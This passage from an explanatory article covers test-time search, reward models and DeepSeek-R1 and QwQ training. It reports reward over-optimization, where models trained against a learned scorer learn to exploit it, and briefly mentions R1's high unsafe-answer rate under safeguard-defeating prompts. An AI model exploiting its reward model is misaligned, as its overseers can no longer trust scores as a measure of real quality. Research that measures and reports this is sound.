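The reward model in these tests had 8B parameters. A commenter on Hacker News questioned the point of showing that a 1B model could catch up with an 8B model when another 8B model was scoring its solutions. Snell and colleagues avoided this problem by building their reward model from the same base model that generated the solutions. The commenter found the 3B result fairer, but estimated that generating 256 solutions with a 3B model and scoring them with an 8B model would take about 40 times as much computation as one answer from the 70B model (256 × (3 + 8) / 70).

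That estimate is rough, but the objection is sound. The results support the narrower claim that two small models can together match a large one on MATH-500 when given much more computation. This is still useful to someone whose hardware can hold 11B parameters but not 70B.

Comparing methods by the number of solutions also leaves out how long they take. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Longer Thinking in LLMs*, a guide to the Hugging Face code, Paniego timed the methods on one question with eight solutions each. Best-of-N generated 3,087 tokens in 3.5 seconds. Beam search generated only 2,049 but took 10.1 seconds, presumably because it stopped for scoring after every step.

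In February 2025, Liu and colleagues used OpenR's code to test reward models from four developers, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. Whether search helped could depend on the reward model. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, search guided by reward models from Skywork and Alibaba's Qwen team improved steadily as the search budget grew. Search guided by two older families of reward models did worse than majority voting. One of these families, RLHFlow, includes the reward model Hugging Face had used.

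Liu and colleagues blamed a mismatch in training data. A reward model trained on one language model's solutions is less accurate when it scores another's. Best-of-N uses the inaccurate scores only once, at the end, whereas beam search uses them at every step and can discard the correct path early. Hugging Face was probably less affected because its 1B and 3B models made so many errors that even a mediocre reward model helped.

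Reward models can also be biased toward features unrelated to correctness. Liu and colleagues compared two RLHFlow models on the same search and found that one led to nearly twice as many tokens as the other. The solutions in that model's training data were also longer, averaging 333 tokens against 237 for the other.

With the best combination of reward model and search method, the gains were large for small models and modest for big ones.

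| Per cent correct on MATH-500 | One answer | Majority vote | Best search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The 7B model needed a 72B reward model to reach 91.0%, so the Hacker News objection applies more strongly here. Search also helped less on harder problems. The same pair scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, while a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 63.3% without search, and 92.4% on MATH-500. This is the study's most telling comparison for replicating o1, because search made an ordinary model score close to a reasoning model only on the easier test.

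Search can still improve long reasoning. It raised the distilled 7B model's score on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 83.3%. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) reported a similar benefit when a 1.5B scorer, trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces, guided DeepSeek's distilled models. This guided search beat both majority voting and best-of-N.

### Over-optimization

Searching more extensively with an imperfect reward model can make the answers worse, an effect called over-optimization. Suppose a reward model overrates one bad answer in a thousand. Such an answer will rarely appear among four candidates, but it almost certainly will among several thousand, and best-of-N will choose it.

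Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements on the scale they needed would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the 6-billion-parameter one. As they selected more intensely, the larger model's score first rose and then fell.

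For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual output. It grows slowly, from 1.35 for 16 samples to 2.13 for 256 and 3.16 for 60,000. The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it, so the true score peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.0 at about 150 samples, and by 60,000 samples the score has dropped to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more training data both improved the true score.

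Later work supports the general pattern. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) showed in a theoretical analysis that neither majority voting nor best-of-N reliably maintains its performance as the number of samples grows. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70B model as the ground truth and derived a law that accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

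None of this shows at what point more search on mathematics problems will start to make results worse. Gao and colleagues studied answers to general instructions, with one score per answer. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model kept extending its lead as the number of solutions grew. Hugging Face's best-of-N results had levelled off at 256 solutions but had not fallen. On easy problems with large budgets, its beam search came closer to the predicted failure.

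### The Fudan roadmap

Over-optimization was central to the most detailed public guess about o1, which Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory published on 18 December 2024. Their paper surveys earlier research and organizes it into a four-part plan, but reports no experiments of its own.

*Policy initialization* prepares the model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. It covers initial training on text, fine-tuning on instructions, and adding six behaviours that Zeng and colleagues identified in OpenAI's transcripts: analysing the problem, dividing it into tasks, carrying them out, proposing alternatives, evaluating the result and correcting mistakes. *Reward design* sets what earns a high score, and whether scores apply to steps or only to the answer. *Search* uses those scores to find better solutions than the model would produce in a single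 attempt. *Learning* changes the model's parameters so that it produces such solutions more readily.

Search and learning form a loop in which the model searches for solutions to a set of problems, improves by training on the results, and then searches again. The precedent was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that reached superhuman strength by repeatedly learning from its own tree searches. GAIR's first attempt, which turned search trees into training examples, corresponds to a single pass of this loop. Repeating the loop many times is slow for a language model because search takes longer than training. Zeng and colleagues cited one project that took up to a week on the MATH data set, with most of that time spent on search.

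They made separate guesses about each part of o1:

- **Reward.** OpenAI probably combined several kinds. For mathematics and code, process rewards were more likely than outcome rewards, and could be derived from final answers.
- **Search during training.** This was more likely to be tree search, in which they included best-of-N, with external feedback such as running code or checking a calculation.
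- **Search while answering.** o1 was more likely to use sequential revision, improving one line of reasoning step by step, with internal guidance from the model's own judgement.
- **Learning.** Training probably began by imitating the best solutions found, and moved to reinforcement learning or preference training once imitation stopped helping.

The guess about how o1 answers questions rested partly on the risk of over-optimization. During training, a developer can check solutions against known answers or run the code. When a user asks a new question, there is usually nothing to check against, so an external search would have to rely on a reward model. That model was trained on solutions typical of an earlier stage of the language model, so its scores are least reliable on the unusual solutions that a large search tends to find. Zeng and colleagues therefore expected accuracy to fall eventually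 as the search grew. OpenAI's graph showed accuracy still rising, so they inferred that o1 mainly guided itself. They added that the transcripts read like revisions and that tree search over such long reasoning would take a great deal of computation.

The graph is weaker evidence than Zeng and colleagues suggested, because a good enough reward model could also have produced a rising curve over that range. Their conclusion was still close to the one Nathan Lambert had reached two weeks earlier. They called o1's thinking "search", but used the word broadly enough to include a model revising its own reasoning. Their guesses about training differed more from the recipe DeepSeek published a month later, along with an account of its failed attempts to use process rewards and tree search.

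The roadmap also sorted the open projects by component, including three not yet mentioned here. Thinking Claude and g1 only prompt an existing model to reason at length. The third, o1-coder, generates test cases for programming problems and rewards code that passes them. In the table, "sampling" means the model writes solutions without a guided search.

| Project | Reward | Search in training | Learning from the results | Search while answering |
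| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g1, Thinking Claude | none | none | none | sampling |
| Open O1, GAIR Part 2 | none | none | none | sampling |
| GAIR Part 1 | process | beam search | imitation | sampling |
| OpenR | process | sampling | reinforcement learning | Monte Carlo tree search |
| STILL-1 | outcome | sampling | preference training | Monte Carlo tree search |
| STILL-2 | outcome | sampling | preference training or imitation | sampling |
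| Marco-o1 | outcome | Monte Carlo tree search | imitation | Monte Carlo tree search |
| o1-coder | process | Monte Carlo tree search | reinforcement learning or preference training | Monte Carlo tree search |

Some entries in the Fudan roadmap are doubtful. Marco-o1's reward was the model's confidence, which is internal guidance by the roadmap's definitions, and the Marco-o1 paper listed outcome rewards as future work. OpenR's code included Monte Carlo tree search, but its reported search results came from best-of-N and beam search. The roadmap left out the reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Kimi's developer and Skywork because those companies had not disclosed their techniques.

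## Reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, QwQ and the recipe of January 2025

In November 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ. Both models, which the Fudan roadmap left out, scored about as well as o1-preview in mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the recipe for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The recipe used neither tree search nor a process reward model. R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, learned to reason at length without any example traces.

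### DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, put R1-Lite-Preview online on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH. The scores below come from *Reasoning Revealed*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives competitors ratings similar to those used in chess.

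| | R1-Lite-Preview | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, per cent | 52.5 | 44.6 |
| MATH, per cent | 91.6 | 85.5 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1,450 | 1,428 |

R1-Lite-Preview scored lower than o1-preview on the other three tests DeepSeek reported: GPQA (science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

The AIME lead amounts to between two and three problems. The six-point lead on MATH is not secure either, because scores depend on how each company ran the test. A commenter on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* pointed out that DeepSeek listed GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH, while OpenAI's o1 post listed it at 60.3%, a difference of 16 points. Another commenter tried DeepSeek's model and found it level with o1-preview on school competition problems, but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding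 a short story.

DeepSeek also published a version of OpenAI's test-time graph. Accuracy on AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000, an average of at most 23 points for each tenfold increase. The announcement did not explain how DeepSeek had varied the length of the reasoning, which users of the chatbot could not control. It included no counterpart to OpenAI's training graph.

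DeepSeek released the preview only as a chatbot, free for up to 50 messages a day. It displayed the model's full reasoning, so the Renmin team could use it as a teacher. DeepSeek promised open models and an API "soon", but Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that it had not shared a model card or training details. The weights it released in January were for R1, which has more parameters and a different base model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. R1's recipe is therefore only indirect evidence of how DeepSeek trained the preview.

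### QwQ-32B-Preview and QwQ-32B

The Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later and did publish the weights, under a licence that allows commercial use. Qwen reported 50.0% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH-500, 65.2% on GPQA and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench.

DeepSeek later listed the same model at 54.5% on GPQA and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. The programming gap may come from different problems, since DeepSeek's set ran to January 2025. Different problems can't explain the GPQA gap if both companies used the usual 198 questions, in which case the gap would be about 21 answers. DeepSeek averaged 64 responses per question, so its figure is probably steadier, though it was testing a competitor's model.

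Qwen acknowledged that the model could switch languages unexpectedly, reason in circles without reaching an answer, and do poorly on common sense and nuances of language. In his blog post *QwQ*, Simon Willison described asking in English for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and getting an essay in Chinese, followed after 227 seconds by the drawing.

One of Qwen's own examples shows both the model's strength and its tendency to repeat itself. The model was asked to add one pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that it equals 479. It tried about twenty placements, working one of them out three times with the same wrong result, and twice raised the possibility that it needed subtraction or division. It then found 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, checked the sum and stopped. Unlike a tree search, it had no mechanism for keeping track of what it had already tried.

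Qwen's announcement of QwQ gave almost no detail about its method. It ended with a list of research areas, including process reward models, critiques written by language models and reinforcement learning with "system feedback", but Qwen did not say which of these it had used to build QwQ.

The team disclosed more with QwQ-32B in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's paper. Qwen started from a "cold-start checkpoint", a model already fine-tuned on some examples, and then applied reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a server ran the model's code against test cases. *Compact Reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article, described a second stage that covered instruction following, tool use and human preferences, with rewards from an unspecified reward model and some rule-based checks. QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on AIME 2024,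 compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times larger. Qwen did not say where the cold-start examples came from, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from distillation.

### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The model had been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company turned it into R1-Zero by repeating one training step 10,400 times.

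In each step, the model receives 32 questions with checkable answers and writes 16 attempts at each. The prompt includes a short instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, with no guidance on how to reason. A program then gives each attempt an outcome reward, checking mathematical answers against a key and running code on a set of tests. A second, equally weighted reward is for using the tags properly.

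The algorithm that turns these scores into training is called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the fruit problem and only one ends in 146. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three attempts were correct, each would have an advantage of 0.58 and the failure would have −1.73. A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about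 accuracy from the question.

Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over all attempts, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how far one update can go. With ε = 0.2, for example, making the correct attempt more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective any further. DeepSeek set ε to 10 when it trained R1, a very loose limit, because it found that a tight one blocked learning from many tokens. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift, which is mild at 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every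 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt. If the model first counts 36 pieces in the fourth basket, then corrects the error and reaches 146, the attempt gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and nobody has to label the error or the correction.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argued that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, since the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO doesn't need the second model, which saves much of the memory and computation.

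During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote. These figures appear in both the current version of DeepSeek's paper and the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

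The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The evidence for a sudden change is mixed. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. At least some of the model's apparent discovery may have resulted from the higher limit.

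The computation cost less than the guesses of autumn 2024 implied. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which it priced at $202,000, and it put the total for R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000. These figures cover only the last step, and exclude the base model and earlier experiments on smaller models, which DeepSeek had already paid for.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

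1. **Cold start.** The company collected correct R1-Zero traces for thousands of problems and had people and DeepSeek-V3, its chat model, rewrite them in a more natural style. It fine-tuned the base model on the result.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** This followed the R1-Zero procedure, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 generated solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
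4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Rule-based rewards continued for reasoning, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the model's scores at these stages. Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge general chat answers. The scores in the o1 column are for the December 2024 version, and DeepSeek took them from OpenAI's reports.

| Per cent | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 | o1 |
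| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | not given |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, and the cruder R1-Zero was nearly as good. Most of the later work went into making the model pleasant to use, and R1's GPQA score stayed below R1-Zero's. Stage 1 is also a distillation experiment, since training on a few thousand rewritten traces raised a base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before it had any reinforcement learning of its own.

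R1's reasoning traces sound human partly because of a product decision. DeepSeek wrote that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and that R1 therefore uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. It warned that these vivid patterns mainly reflect its own engineering and could lead users to trust them too much.

Training against the learned reward models in stage 4 led to over-optimization, as the studies of that problem would predict. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

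R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote among 16 GPT-4o attempts barely improved its score, even though together they used more tokens than one R1 attempt. GPT-4o does not routinely correct itself, and extra samples did little to make up for the lack of a long reasoning trace.

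Releasing the weights created a safety risk. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, and to 85.9% when the questions came with instructions designed to defeat its safeguards. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. A filter in DeepSeek's own service cut R1's 85.9% to 4.3%, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to supply their own filter.

### The search methods DeepSeek abandoned

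DeepSeek had tried two of the techniques that the Fudan group thought were probably used to train o1. It gave three reasons for dropping one of them, process reward models. First, general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer learns to exploit it, so the scorer must be retrained repeatedly. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

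DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search, following the example of the Go programs. The model broke its answers into parts, a value model guided the search, and DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions it found. At each point in a text there are far more possible continuations than legal moves in chess, so DeepSeek capped the number explored from each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses limited everything else. Search with a pre-trained value model could improve answers, but DeepSeek could not get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model.

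DeepSeek reported these failures without giving scores. They come from one company's early experiments, and DeepSeek cautioned that they do not mean the methods cannot work. Still, the reports show that o1-level results in mathematics did not require these methods.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning for a smaller model

DeepSeek also compared the two routes on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy for more than 10,000 steps in the style of R1-Zero and trained another only to imitate the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

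| Per cent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation was clearly the better choice for anyone with access to a strong teacher model. This partly answers GAIR's case against distillation, but not its point that somebody has to train the first teacher. DeepSeek similarly concluded that going further would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

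Reinforcement learning could take a model of that size beyond 47.0%. QwQ-32B, which started from the same Qwen2.5-32B, reached 79.5% two months later with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Compatibly with this, *Demystifying Long CoT Reasoning in LLMs* reports in its abstract that fine-tuning first is not strictly necessary but makes the later training simpler and more efficient. It also reports that long reasoning tends to emerge with more training computation but is not guaranteed to.

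### What the base model already contained

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so R1-Zero depended heavily on what its base model had already learned. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7B and 16B models failed. The models' responses grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Guo and colleagues concluded that base models already have "substantial potential" for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

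It is still fair to ask whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws out what the base model already has. GRPO favours drawing out existing ability, at least initially, because a problem that the model fails in all sixteen attempts provides no accuracy signal. But as the model improves on easier problems, it may occasionally solve some of the harder ones, which then become useful for training. A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on single attempts is compatible with both explanations. A better test would give the base model hundreds of attempts per problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the base model never does.

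Some of that prior ability may have come from OpenAI's models. In the current version of its paper, DeepSeek wrote that the base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek said it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI during the final phase of that training. To test whether the method depended on leaked reasoning traces, it also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's traces, but it does not rule out that R1 benefited from OpenAI's earlier models.

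Test problems can leak into training data as well. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated. MATH-500 is one of these older tests. The same risk affects the Qwen2.5 models, on which GAIR, the Renmin team, s1 and LIMO built. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 80.0% on MATH-500 before the Renmin team trained it to reason at length, and it could have memorized some of the answers.

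Newer problems are a better check for contamination. On one of the two AIME 2025 exams, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0. R1's 75% is a little below its score for the previous year, but with so few problems, a drop this small is no sign of serious contamination.

Open-weight models have kept improving. DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Willison, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, November 2025). In late 2026, the best open-weight reasoning models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones.
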